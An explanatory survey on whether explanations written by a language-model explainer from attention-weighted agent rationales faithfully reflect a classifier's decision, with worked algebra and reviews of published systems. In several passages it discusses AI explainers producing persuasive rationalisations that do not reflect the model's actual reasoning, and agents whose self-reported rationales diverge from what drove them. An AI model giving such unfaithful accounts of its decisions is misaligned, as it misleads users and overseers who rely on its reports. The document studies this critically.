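# Do explanations built from attention-weighted agent evidence reflect a classifier's decision?

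## The claim, and what it means for an explanation to be faithful

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "spam" or "hateful", to a piece of writing. Classifiers built on neural networks are often accurate, but people affected by a label often want reasons for it, and nobody can read those reasons off the network's many learned numbers. In one design, several language models, called agents, each write a short analysis of the input from a different angle. A trained classifier combines the analyses and outputs a label. Another language model, the explainer, then writes an explanation for the user based on the analyses the classifier gave the most weight. This explanation appears to come from the evidence behind the label, and researchers in explainable AI call it faithful if it really does.

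### The pipeline in one example

Suppose a social media site checks posts for hate speech, and someone writes, "Funny how this street went downhill the year they moved in." Three agents examine the post. One checks the wording and finds no slurs or insults. Another looks for a target and notes that the writer blames a group of newcomers for the street's decline. The third considers context and finds no sign of irony or quotation. Each agent reports its findings in a few sentences, which are called its rationale.

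An encoder turns each rationale into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the text. The classifier gives each vector a learned attention weight. The weights are never negative and sum to one. Suppose they are 0.15 for wording, 0.70 for target and 0.15 for context. The classifier multiplies each vector by its weight and adds the results, and a final layer turns the sum into a score for "hateful". Here the score is high enough that the label is "hateful". The explainer then receives the post, the rationales, the weights and the label, with an instruction to base its explanation on the most heavily weighted rationales. It writes that the post blames a group of people for the decline of a street, and that nothing suggests a joke.

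Published systems combine these parts in different ways. In *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026), language models write analyses of a video's content and of outside evidence, and a small "judge model" fuses the encoded texts through attention. The system shows the user these analyses as the explanation. *LLM-Grounded Explainable AI for Supply Chain Risk Early Warning* (2026) includes the explainer step, in which a language model receives attention-derived weights and other evidence, with an instruction to reason only from that material. However, these weights belong to neighbouring cells on a map, not to agents.

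The claim is that the explainer's text reflects how the classifier used its evidence. In the example, this means that the target agent's rationale moved the score towards "hateful" more than the other two did, and that the explanation puts this rationale first *because* it did so. This causal link is an important part of the claim, since a language model that saw only the post and the label would probably have picked the same reason, which is the obvious one.

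### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definitions. Plausibility is "how convincing the interpretation is to humans", and faithfulness is "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". An explanation can have either property without the other. In one example similar to the explainer, a separate component trained on human-written explanations generates a text about a model's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg regard plausibility as the dominant property of such a text and see no guarantee that it is faithful.

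Jacovi and Goldberg worry about what people do with explanations. A judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, may believe that the model reasoned in a way it did not. They think this may be the worst case. They also use an invented example to show why usefulness is no substitute for faithfulness. In it, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with these highlights than without them, because highlighted punctuation would warn them of errors, but none of the highlights would show what the model relied on.

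Human approval therefore cannot settle the matter. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that give reasons, draw the same line: agreement with the reasons that people mark measures plausibility, and does not establish that the model used those reasons. (Their "rationales" are snippets of the input, not texts by agents, and "rationalizing" a prediction in that literature often just means finding such snippets.)

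Here, a rationalisation is an explanation that argues for the label without depending on how the classifier reached it. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) defines rationalised explanations slightly differently, as ones that persuade people but cite features that did not cause the decision. If an explainer ignores the weights but happens to name the target agent's rationale, its explanation is a rationalisation under the first definition but not the second. The explanation is correct for this post only by luck, so it gives no reason to trust the explainer on the next post.

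Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn", because any readable account simplifies the computation and so must be wrong somewhere. They prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given purpose, on a given task or set of inputs. An explanation that names only the leading rationale might be enough for a user who wants to appeal the decision but not for an engineer looking for a fault.

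### Two meanings of "post-hoc"

Critics of generated explanations often call them post-hoc, which can refer to when an explanation is made or to what information it uses. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes post-hoc methods as those that explain a model's behaviour after it has run, without changing the model. Some of these methods read the model's internal values. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) instead describes post-hoc methods as using only pairs of inputs and outputs, with no knowledge of the model.

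Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes a game-playing system in which one model chose the actions and another learned to produce explanations like those of human players. He warned that such explanations may not describe the first model's decisions faithfully, however plausible they look. *A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) also uses a separate explainer. It writes after the decision, using the document, the assigned class and a list of important words, but no internal values from the classifier. The list still gives it some information about the classifier's behavior, because two of the three methods used to produce the list run the classifier many times on altered inputs.

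But an explanation produced after the prediction can still draw on the model's internals. *Routing-Aware Explanations for Mixture of Experts Graph Models in Malware Detection* (2026) describes a detector in which a router assigns weights to several specialised sub-models. After the prediction, a standard method scores how much each part of the program mattered to each sub-model, and the system averages these scores using the router's weights. The paper calls the result post-hoc, which is accurate about timing, but the result still depends on how the detector weighted its sub-models for that program.

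The explainer in the hate speech example always writes after the label exists, so its explanations are post-hoc in timing. That is weak evidence that they are unfaithful, since investigators also write accident reports after the accident and can be right about the cause. The dispute is over whether the way the classifier used the rationales shapes the text. Giving the explainer the weights makes this possible but does not ensure it, because the explainer also has the post and the label, which are enough to write a persuasive explanation.

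### A working criterion

A thought experiment separates a faithful explanation from a rationalisation. Suppose the post, the three rationales and the label "hateful" stay the same, and only the way the classifier combined the rationales changes. In one version the target rationale influenced the decision most, and in another the context rationale did. A faithful explanation would differ between the two versions, while a rationalisation would read the same because it depends only on the post, the rationales and the label.

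In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied similar reasoning to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier's prediction. They replaced the learned parameters of trained networks with random ones, layer by layer from the top, and compared the maps before and after. Maps from one popular method, Guided Backpropagation, did not change even as the network lost everything it had learned. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no trained model. A map that doesn't depend on what the model has learned cannot help anyone debug the model. The criterion for the explainer has to be stricter and also hold the label fixed, because scrambling the classifier would often flip the label, and any explainer that is given the label would then change its text, whether or not it was faithful.

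The criterion is only a minimum requirement. An explainer that always gave the most credit to the *least* used rationale would also change its text from version to version, so the explanation should specifically give more credit to the rationales whose contribution rose. A language model's wording also varies between runs, so only changes beyond that variation count.

Tapwal and colleagues test for the opposite failure in language models that judge between two summaries. They keep the summaries the same but change a label saying which kind of system wrote each one. In cases where the verdict stays the same, they measure how much the explanation changes. They treat a change as a sign of rationalisation, since the evidence is the same, though the false label could also have led the judge to the same verdict through different reasoning. An explanation should therefore depend on how the evidence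 was used, not on irrelevant cues.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that Jacovi and Goldberg's framework leaves the practical details open, and proposes instead that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. This criterion is easier to test and captures much of what users want, but a rationalisation can satisfy it. If the classifier mostly responds to sensible features, a text that cites sensible features will help an observer predict its output, even if the explainer never used the weights. The working criterion requires dependence, which is what the claim asserts.

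It also conflicts with an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found underlying existing tests. Under their "Model Assumption", two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning, so a method that explains two such models differently is unfaithful. But if the target and context agents always reach the same conclusion, a classifier that reads only the target rationale and one that reads only the context rationale can label every post alike. Deleting the target rationale would remove the first classifier's evidence and leave the second unaffected. A faithful explainer should describe the two differently because they used different evidence. The Model Assumption therefore has to be set aside for the question of how a classifier used its rationales.

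### Faithful to what?

So far, "how the classifier used its evidence" has meant what happens between the rationales and the label. A user whose post has disappeared probably wants to know something broader, namely what in the post led to the label. An explanation can be faithful in the first sense but not the second. Suppose the target agent reacted to the author's username but wrote a plausible rationale about blaming newcomers. If the classifier relied on that rationale and the explainer reports this, the explanation is faithful to the classifier's use of the rationales but not to the whole system. A user who rewrites the sentence about newcomers and posts again under the same name will get the same label. This could happen in practice because, as Chaduvula and colleagues note, agents' reasoning texts are self-reported and can diverge from what drove their behaviour.

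Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, give a way to keep the targets apart. They treat a model as a chain of steps and an explanation as two things joined together: evidence taken from the model, such as attention weights, and an interpretation of what that evidence means. They suggest scoring the faithfulness of the whole as

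Φ = Σᵢ εᵢφᵢ

where εᵢ stands for how much the evidence can reveal about step i, and φᵢ for how accurately the interpretation describes that step. A step on which the evidence is silent adds nothing. The attention weights bear on the step that combines the rationales. They reveal nothing about how an agent got from the post to its text.

The attention weights may not capture all of the agents' influence on the label. The judge model in *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* also rescales the agents' numerical confidence that a video is fake and adds it to its own score. This influence bypasses the attention weights, so an explanation based on the weights alone would omit it.

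In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) discusses a different problem, using language models to explain human choices, but sets the same requirement. Researchers should first name what they are trying to explain, then show that their evidence rules out weaker interpretations, including that the system only predicts accurately and then adds a persuasive narrative. A classifier with an explainer attached could be doing only that, and its accuracy and the quality of its prose would look the same either way.

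### The three links

The claim needs three things to be true together.

The narrower target requires the classifier to respond to the analysis a reader sees in the rationales. It might respond to something else in the text, most likely wording that gives the label away, which is called label leakage. If the target agent ends with "this is clearly hateful", the classifier can use that verdict and ignore the observation about newcomers, which is the part the explainer will pass on to the user. The wider target also requires the rationale to reflect what in the post led the agent to write it.

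The weights must measure use. A weight of 0.70 scales a vector, but the claim needs it to indicate how far that rationale moved the score, and a number that cannot be negative has no way to show that a rationale pulled against the label. *OmicSync* (2026), a system that groups regions of tissue using RNA, protein and microscope images, has a simpler form of the problem. Its explainer receives three learned weights as a proxy for the contribution of each data source. Before the system combines the sources, however, it drops any whose weight is below 0.3 and rescales the rest. With weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the explainer would see a quarter of the weight on a source that the final sum leaves out. (Some of its information may still get in, because an earlier layer mixes the three.)

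Finally, the explainer must report the weights correctly, emphasizing each rationale according to its weight and not adding better arguments of its own. *OmicSync* scores its explanations for what it calls faithfulness, for instance by measuring the share of supplied gene and protein names that the text mentions. Such a score tests only this last link. A text could include every supplied name and still mislead if the accompanying weights did not measure what the model used.

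## How these systems are built, and what the explainer is shown

The pipeline in the hate speech example combines parts that researchers have published separately. Some systems feed language models' written analyses into a trained classifier, and others pass a model's internal weights to a language model that writes an explanation. None of the systems below does both and also tells the explainer to follow the most heavily weighted rationales, so none of their authors makes the claim. Their designs still show what information such an explainer would receive and how researchers have checked explanations of this kind.

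### Weighted experts with an explaining step

The closest match is *MoMoE* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2025), which combines several small language models, called experts, to moderate Reddit comments. One version has seven community experts, each trained on the removal decisions of one Reddit community, and another has five rule experts, each trained on one kind of rule violation. An expert reads a comment and answers True (remove it) or False (keep it), without writing a rationale.

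The experts' weights come from a separate step. In one variant, a classifier predicts the comment's community or type of violation, and its probabilities become the weights. In the other, the weights depend on how closely the comment resembles earlier comments from each group. Goyal and colleagues chose not to learn the weights from the removal decisions because they wanted the allocation to be transparent. A weight of 0.35 on the "Civility and Respect" expert therefore means the comment resembles the cases that expert handles.

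How much the weight matters to the decision depends on how the system combines the votes. One option is a weighted sum,

s = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ

where wᵢ is an expert's weight and vᵢ is 1 for a vote to remove and 0 for a vote to keep. The system removes the comment if s is above 0.5. Under this rule, the weight is exactly what a vote to remove adds to the score. An expert with more than half of the weight always gets its way, because the others cannot outvote it. When the weights came from the classifier, a single expert settled 72.7% of predictions in the community version and 69.3% in the rule version. An explanation that named only the top expert would have identified the right one in those cases.

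The other option is a majority vote among the experts with the highest weights. The weights then determine which experts vote, but every vote counts equally, so if all the experts vote, the weights have no effect on the label. This case is realistic because the community version did best with majority voting and generally improved as more experts took part. The same explanation crediting the top expert could therefore be faithful under the weighted sum and misleading under the majority vote.

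The explainer, GPT-4o, receives a record of the decision, including the experts' votes and weights, and fills in a short template. In one published example, the text recommends that a moderator review the comment, gives "Hate Speech" as the reason and names "Civility and Respect" as the top expert, with a weight of 0.35. It also reports low consensus (two of five experts) and a decision to remove the comment with a confidence of 0.58. If only those two experts voted for removal, a majority vote would have kept the comment, so the weights decided the outcome.

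The same explanation quotes two phrases from the comment, "go back to your country" and "lmao", as likely causes of the decision. GPT-4o chooses these phrases itself. The experts only answer True or False, so their votes cannot show which words influenced them. A moderator would probably find the quoted phrases the most convincing part of the explanation, even though they have the least connection to the decision.

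Goyal and colleagues checked 120 explanations by hand, four from each of 30 communities, and found that all of them reliably reflected the record. This is good evidence that GPT-4o can restate a short, structured record correctly. But it is a weak test of the quoted phrases, because the record contains no word-level evidence to compare them with.

### How rationales reach the classifier

The claim is about written rationales, but the experts in MoMoE produce no text. An explanation built on rationales can be faithful only if the classifier uses them, and published systems differ a great deal in whether it does.

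At one extreme, the classifier's only input is a text written by an agent. *SEVADE* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) detects sarcasm with up to six analysing agents, all run on GPT-4o. For example, one looks for clashes between the literal meaning and what people know about the world, and another looks for rhetorical devices such as exaggeration. Each agent gives a sarcasm score between 0 and 1 and a written explanation. A controller repeatedly picks the agent whose score is closest to 0.5 and asks it to reconsider in light of the others' findings. It can also bring in further agents if the analysis seems incomplete or contradictory. Another agent then summarises everything in a single text, and a small classifier based on the language model BERT predicts the label from that summary.

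In this system, the summary serves as the explanation, so no separate explainer writes one after the label is chosen. The advantage is that the user can read everything the classifier read. However, the user cannot see which sentences affected the classifier's decision. The classifier also assigns no weights to agents, because their analyses are merged before it reads them.

Merging can also hide disagreement. Liu and colleagues analyse an error involving a post from an online debate. The writer asks for an example of Newton finding empirical evidence of God and adds, "I suspect that you can't." The post is not sarcastic, but two agents gave it a sarcasm score of 0.8. A third gave it 0.2 and described the tone as critical but straightforward. The summary stated that the agents "predominantly indicate sarcasm", and the classifier labelled the post sarcastic. An explainer working from this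 summary would have had little chance to report the third agent's correct objection.

Liu and colleagues also removed one agent at a time and measured the loss of accuracy. On a set of English tweets, accuracy fell from 84.4% to 71.8% when they removed the agent that checks whether the language fits the situation. This intervention shows that the agent helps the system as a whole, but not how much it contributed to the label of any one tweet, which an explanation for a user would need.

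At the other extreme, the rationales never reach the classifier. *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* (Inoshita and Mizuno, 2025) also divides sarcasm detection among agents. One agent scores how positive the literal wording is, from −1 to 1. Another imagines a situation in which someone might say this, and a third scores how positively people would normally judge that situation. The system subtracts the third agent's score from the first agent's to measure the mismatch. A further agent scores how likely it is that the speaker intends sarcasm. The scoring agents also write rationales, which the system keeps for display and for diagnosing errors. The final classifier, a logistic regression, takes only numbers as input.

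Logistic regression makes the last step unusually easy to inspect. It computes

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ

where p is the probability of sarcasm, b is a constant, xⱼ is an input and wⱼ is its learned coefficient. Each product wⱼxⱼ is a signed contribution: a positive one pushes towards "sarcastic" and a negative one pushes away from it. Attention weights have no such sign.

Inoshita and Mizuno expand the size of the mismatch (D), the intention score (T) and a marker for opposite signs into about two dozen inputs, including D × T, √T, D − T and T − D. They report a positive coefficient for T − D and a negative one for D − T as two findings that fit their theory of sarcasm. But each input is the negative of the other, so the coefficients express a single effect. A reader who wanted to know how much the intention agent moved a particular label would have to add up every term that contains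 T and decide how to divide the terms that also contain D.

Even so, a reader can use the scores to see where a decision went wrong. The system failed to detect sarcasm in "A truly charming publication. Overflowing with the warmth of human goodness." The literal wording and the expected judgement both scored 0.8, so there was no mismatch, and the intention score was only 0.1. With these inputs, "not sarcastic" is an unsurprising result. The classifier never reads the written rationales, so rewriting them while keeping the scores fixed would not change the label. The rationales may help a reader understand where the scores came from, but an explainer that followed them would not be describing the classifier's input.

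Between these extremes, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FACTGUARD*, give a fake news classifier both the rationale and the original article. A language model extracts the main content of the article and writes a rationale about whether the story fits common sense. The system encodes both texts and lets each attend to the other, which produces two sets of features, f₁ and f₂. It scales them by learned weights w₁ and w₂ and joins them to the features of the article, f_N. The classifier therefore reads

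[f_N ; w₁f₁ ; w₂f₂]

where the semicolons mean that the lists of numbers are placed end to end. Each weight lies between 0 and 1, but the two need not sum to one, so both can be high or low at the same time. They also belong to two parallel branches that mix the extracted content with the rationale. A high weight on one branch does not point to a particular text that an explainer could quote.

The article's own features have no such weight. On a Chinese dataset, the full system was 80.4% accurate, and accuracy fell to 77.3% without the rationale and to 72.2% without the article. An explanation based only on the weighted features would therefore leave out the input whose removal lowered accuracy the most. He and colleagues do not add an explainer, and they list making the weighting more interpretable as future work. Their experiments measure accuracy and related scores. Removing the module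 that sets the weights lowered accuracy on the Chinese data by about two points, so the weighting is useful, but a weight can be useful without showing how much its feature contributed to the decision.

The video system from the previous section fuses written analyses through attention, which is closer to the first half of the design, but it has no separate explainer.

### Weights passed to a language model

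Other systems use the second half of the design, but with measurements as evidence rather than agents' texts. *LLM-Grounded Explainable AI for Supply Chain Risk Early Warning* divides the sea around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach into cells about 11 kilometres wide. For each cell, a network predicts whether the share of slow-moving ships will rise the next day, partly by attending to neighbouring cells. The explainer, GPT-4o-mini, receives the predicted probability, five features of the cell and the two neighbours with the highest attention-derived weights. It is instructed to act as a risk analyst and fill in six sections, including one on the neighbours' influence.

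These weights differ somewhat from the ones the network used. The network has four attention heads, each of which computes its own weights over the neighbours. To get a single number for each neighbour, the system adds up the heads' raw scores and converts the totals into weights that sum to one. This exaggerates the differences between neighbours when the heads agree. If a cell had two neighbours and every head gave them weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the explainer would receive weights of about 0.84 and 0.16.

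The five features have an even weaker link to the network. The system picks the features furthest from that day's average across cells, then labels each as raising or lowering risk based on correlations across the whole dataset. Neither step uses anything the network has learned. If another network gave the same probability for different reasons, the explainer would receive the same five features with the same labels. By the working criterion in the previous section, this part of the explanation cannot be faithful to how the network used its evidence, even if it happens to be correct.

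The paper reports that 498 of the explainer's 500 statements about direction (99.6%) were consistent, meaning that each matched the label the prompt had supplied for that feature. The score therefore shows that GPT-4o-mini rarely contradicts its prompt. It does not cover what the explainer wrote about the neighbours or its suggestions for changes that would alter the prediction.

*OmicSync*, the tissue-mapping system, gives its explainer a fuller record. For each spot of tissue, Llama-3.3-70B receives the assigned region, the model's confidence, the runner-up region and the gap between the two regions. It also receives the weights of the three data sources, a measure of how unstable those weights are, and the regions of the five nearest spots. It is instructed not to mention genes, proteins or biological facts that are not in the record.

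The record lists the top features only for the data source with the highest weight. If that source is RNA, the explainer receives no list of important proteins, so it is much less able to build its explanation around them. In the hate speech example, the equivalent would be giving the explainer only the target agent's rationale. This constrains the explainer more than instructing it to follow the weights, because the weights shape the explanation even if the explainer ignores every number. But withholding the other evidence also makes errors in the weights harder to notice and leaves out any sources that favored a different decision.

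The other two automatic scores for the explanations also compare the text with the record, like the count of gene and protein names described earlier. One checks whether the language is more cautious when the weights are unstable, and the other checks whether the text describes the neighbouring spots correctly. A variant of the system also uses all three scores as a reward when training the model that assigns the regions. On breast cancer tissue, this slightly improved the main measure of clustering quality, from 45.73 to 46.72. The reward favours assignments that are easy to describe from the record, but it does not test whether the record shows what caused them.

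### Explainers that do not see the weights

A system can have learned weights and still leave them out of the explanation. In *A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification*, a critic component learns how much weight to give each of two text encoders for each document. (The core "agents" here are trained encoders and small neural networks, not prompted language models.) Combining the two encoders without this weighting gave 88.74% accuracy, slightly worse than the better encoder alone, while the core system with the critic reached 90.72%. But the explainer receives only the document, its class and a list of important words, so it cannot report which encoder was weighted more heavily. The paper states that the resulting text is not a causal account of the decision, and the same caution would apply to several of the other systems.

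Some explainers are given even less information. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) trains a language model to write explanations in the manner of individual human annotators. During training, its prompt contains the labels that the annotators chose. In use, the prompt contains the classifier's predicted probabilities for three possible labels. These probabilities show how confident the classifier was, but not why. The explainer has learned to write reasons that fit a person's label, and it does the same for the classifier's output.

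The wording of the prompt matters as well as its contents. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares two kinds of explanation for question-answering models. In one, a language model receives the sentences and words that an attribution method marked as important, and is asked to explain "why the model predicted the answer". In the other, the question-answering model gives its own answer and explains "why the answer follows from the context". The second prompt calls for a good argument, which a model could give without revealing anything about how it arrived at the answer. An explainer that receives rationales and weights may likewise argue for the label rather than explain how the classifier reached it, because the rationales are themselves arguments about the post.

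### What each explainer sees

The table below compares the main systems. For systems without a separate explainer, the table lists what a reader can inspect instead. None of the tests listed changes the weights while holding the label fixed to see whether the explanation changes too.

| System | Label | Rationales | Weights | Signed contributions | Reported tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit moderation (Goyal and colleagues) | Yes | None; experts only vote | Yes | Not listed, but votes and weights give them under the weighted sum | Accuracy; 120 explanations checked against the decision record |
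| Sarcasm, merged analyses (Liu and colleagues) | No separate explainer | Reader can inspect the summary and the agents' texts | None | None | Accuracy, including with agents removed; case study |
| Sarcasm, logistic regression (Inoshita and Mizuno) | No separate explainer | Reader can inspect them, but the classifier does not use them | Regression coefficients, not attention weights | Computable from the coefficients | Accuracy, including with signals removed; coefficients and case studies |
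| Fake news (He and colleagues) | No separate explainer | The classifier uses one, along with the article | Learned, but not used for explanation | None | Accuracy, including with parts removed |
| Port congestion (*LLM-Grounded Explainable AI for Supply Chain Risk Early Warning*) | Yes, as a probability | None; measurements instead | Approximate, for two neighbours | None; directions come from correlations in the dataset | Accuracy; agreement with directions in the prompt |
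| Tissue mapping (*OmicSync*) | Yes, with the runner-up | None; measurements instead | Yes, for three data sources | None | Clustering quality; agreement with the supplied record |
| Document sensitivity (*A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification*) | Yes | None; the document instead | Learned, but not shown | For individual words only, not for the encoders | Accuracy, including with parts removed |

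## What an attention weight over agents measures

Several of these systems pass a learned weight to the explainer as a proxy for how much a source mattered. For the simplest kind of classifier, a few lines of algebra show how a rationale's attention weight relates to its contribution, and that the most heavily weighted rationale can count against the label.

### From weights to contributions

As in the first hate speech example, the classifier works with one vector per rationale, written here as vᵢ. A small network gives each vector a relevance score eᵢ, which can be any number. The softmax function turns these scores into attention weights:

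aᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ)

The exponentials make every number positive, and dividing by their total makes the weights sum to one. For example, relevance scores of 1.79, 1.10 and 0 become weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The classifier then adds up the weighted vectors to get a single pooled vector,

h = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

and a final layer, the head, turns the pooled vector into a score for the label:

s = w·h + b

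Here w is a learned vector and b is a learned constant. The dot means multiplying the matching entries of two vectors and adding the results. A head of this form is linear. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), converts the score s into a probability, so a score above zero gives the label a probability above 1/2.

With a linear head, the classifier gets the same result whether it adds the vectors and then scores the sum, or scores each vector and then adds the scores. The formula for s can therefore be rewritten as

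s = b + Σᵢ aᵢ(w·vᵢ)

Each term aᵢ(w·vᵢ) is one rationale's contribution to the score s. The factor w·vᵢ is the rationale's own score, which is what the classifier would give, leaving b aside, if that rationale had all the weight. Attention weights are never negative, so the sign of a contribution comes from the rationale's own score. The split is exact for s but not for the probability, because the logistic function is nonlinear.

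The weights would rank the contributions correctly if every rationale's own score were the same positive number, but nothing in the design makes these scores equal. Rizzo and colleagues describe a similar condition for linear regression, where a larger coefficient means a larger contribution only if the features are on the same scale.

### Three agents and one post

Suppose someone comments "They finally got what they deserved" under a news report about an arson attack on a refugee hostel. The wording agent finds no slurs or insults. The target agent notes that "they" probably means the hostel's residents. The context agent points out that the post celebrates a violent attack. The classifier gives these rationales the following values, with b = 0:

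| Rationale | Attention weight | Own score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.12 |
| Target | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.45 |
| Context | 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.40 |

The contributions add up to 0.73, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.67, so the label is "hateful". The wording rationale has twice the weight of any other, yet it is the only one that counts against the label. The context rationale has the lowest weight but contributes almost as much as the target rationale, because its score is so high.

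An explainer that followed its instructions would give the absence of slurs as the main reason for calling the post hateful. A capable language model would probably start with the arson attack instead, since the absence of slurs does not support that label. This explanation would be more sensible, but it would be a rationalisation, because it would come from the explainer's own reading of the rationales and not from how the classifier used them. Giving the explainer the contributions as well as the weights would remove the conflict between following its instructions and giving a sensible explanation.

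### Removing a rationale

One way to check a rationale's contribution is to remove it and see how much the score drops. There are two ways to remove it, and the score can drop by a different amount with each.

Zeroing replaces the rationale's vector with zeros and leaves the weights unchanged, so the score drops by exactly the rationale's contribution. Renormalising removes the rationale from the softmax, so the other weights grow until they sum to one. Without the wording rationale, the weights of 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25, and the score rises to 0.75 × 1.5 + 0.25 × 4.0 = 2.125. This raises the probability of "hateful" from 0.67 to 0.89.

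| Rationale removed | Drop after zeroing | Drop after renormalising |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | −0.12 | −1.395 |
| Target | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Context | 0.40 | 0.363 |

(A negative drop is a rise.) Zeroing ranks the target rationale above the context rationale, and renormalising reverses them. This happens because the target rationale has more weight to give up. When it goes, the remaining contributions, which add up to 0.28, are divided by 0.7 and become 0.40. The redistribution recovers 0.12 of the lost score. When the context rationale goes, the remaining 0.33 is divided by only 0.9 and becomes 0.367, which recovers less than 0.04. In general, the drop after renormalising is

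aᵢ/(1 − aᵢ) × (uᵢ − ū)

where uᵢ is the rationale's own score and ū is the weighted average of all the own scores, here 0.73. Renormalising therefore compares a rationale with the average of the evidence, whereas zeroing compares it with nothing.

Removing a rationale can raise the total score even when its contribution is positive. If the wording rationale had an own score of +0.2, its contribution would be +0.12 and the total would be 0.97. Removing it and renormalising the weights would raise the total to 2.125, because its weight would go to stronger support.

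Which method is better depends on the purpose. Zeroing measures what the vector added to the sum that produced this label, which is closer to what the explainer is meant to describe. Renormalising shows what the classifier would have done if the agent had never reported, provided that the classifier scores each rationale's relevance separately. A drawback of zeroing is that it gives the classifier an input that may not have appeared in training, such as a zero vector with 60% of the weight.

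The Shapley value, a well-known method of sharing credit from game theory, does not settle the choice. It adds the items one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each item changes the result when it joins. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) prove in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* that attention weights cannot be Shapley values, except in a degenerate case. Part of their proof relies on the redistribution described above, in which an absent item's attention goes to the others.

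They prove the same for the effects of removing one item at a time. These effects can miss redundant evidence. If a classifier has only two rationales and they are identical, removing either one and renormalising leaves the score unchanged, so both appear useless. Shapley values would credit them equally. *ReaMIL* (2026) notes that highly weighted regions of tissue images can be redundant in this way.

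But calculating Shapley values still requires deciding what "absent" means. In the hostel example, zeroing gives Shapley values of −0.12, 0.45 and 0.40, the same as the contributions. Renormalising gives −1.32, 0.39 and 1.66, if the score without any rationales counts as zero. Both sets add up to 0.73, but the context rationale gets slightly less credit than the target rationale under zeroing and more than four times as much under renormalising.

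### Where attention pooling comes from

Researchers developed this kind of weighted sum for multiple-instance learning, where a model must label a collection of items, called a bag, without labels for the individual items. A bag might be the small patches cut from a large tissue image. Some earlier models scored each item and combined the scores, so it was easy to see which items mattered. Others combined the items' vectors first and classified the result, which tended to label bags more accurately but gave no scores for the items.

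Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, wanted some of the benefits of both. Their model pools the vectors using attention weights, and a two-layer network computes each relevance score from that item's vector alone. In one test, a bag of handwritten digit images was positive if it contained a 9. They show a positive bag of 13 images in which the weights picked out every 9. They also trained a model to detect epithelial cells, the type from which colon cancer starts, using only labels for whole images. In the example they show, the highly weighted patches largely matched those containing such cells.

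These results are encouraging, but Ilse and colleagues describe the weights only as a "proxy" for the scores that an item-level classifier would provide. Their tasks also suit this reading unusually well, because an item can be evidence for a label but not against it. A picture of a 4 does not make it less likely that the bag also contains a 9, so the lack of negative weights matters little. But rationales can be evidence against a label, as when a context agent reports that a post quotes a slur in order to condemn it.

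Bags with no positive items are harder to interpret, because the weights have to sum to one even when there is nothing to find. When *DTFD-MIL* (2022) applied an ordinary attention model to tissue slides, the attention maps for slides without tumours always showed strong false-positive regions. Class probabilities calculated for each patch from the same model correctly marked most of these regions as negative. The maps probably exaggerated the problem, because they rescaled the highest weight in every slide to 1. But an explainer told to follow the top-weighted rationale would do something similar with a harmless post, because some rationale would usually rank first even if all three agents had found nothing.

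Training gives some reason to expect weights and contributions to agree to some extent. When a training post is hateful, training raises the relevance scores of rationales whose own scores are above the weighted average, and when the post is harmless, it raises those of rationales below the average. However, the attention network doesn't receive the label, so it has to learn one rule that works for both kinds of post. Training can also increase a contribution by changing the rationale's vector without changing its weight. The extent of agreement therefore has to be measured. On one synthetic task, Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026), in *CAR-MIL*, found that attention weights separated supporting from opposing items poorly, scoring 53 out of 100, compared with 77 for the signed scores of an additive model.

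### Weights and vector lengths

A large weight has little effect if it multiplies a very short vector. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, using BERT, a language model with many layers of attention. Earlier researchers had found that BERT puts a lot of weight on the marker that separates two passages, which carries little meaning. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length of each vector after multiplying it by its weight, and found that the marker added little information. Its weights and vector lengths had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the two tended to cancel out. This fits an earlier suggestion that BERT puts weight on the marker when it has nothing useful to collect. A classifier could learn to treat a bland rationale the same way, and a high weight on it would then mean that the classifier was taking in very little.

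Kobayashi and colleagues also tested whether weighted lengths were more informative than weights alone in a German-to-English translation model. They used the model's attention to match English words to German ones and compared these matches with matches made by people. In the better of their two set-ups, the lowest error rate for any layer was 29.8% with weights alone and 25.0% with weighted lengths.

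Weighted length is still not the same as contribution, which also depends on the vector's direction:

aᵢ(w·vᵢ) = ‖w‖ × ‖aᵢvᵢ‖ × cos θᵢ

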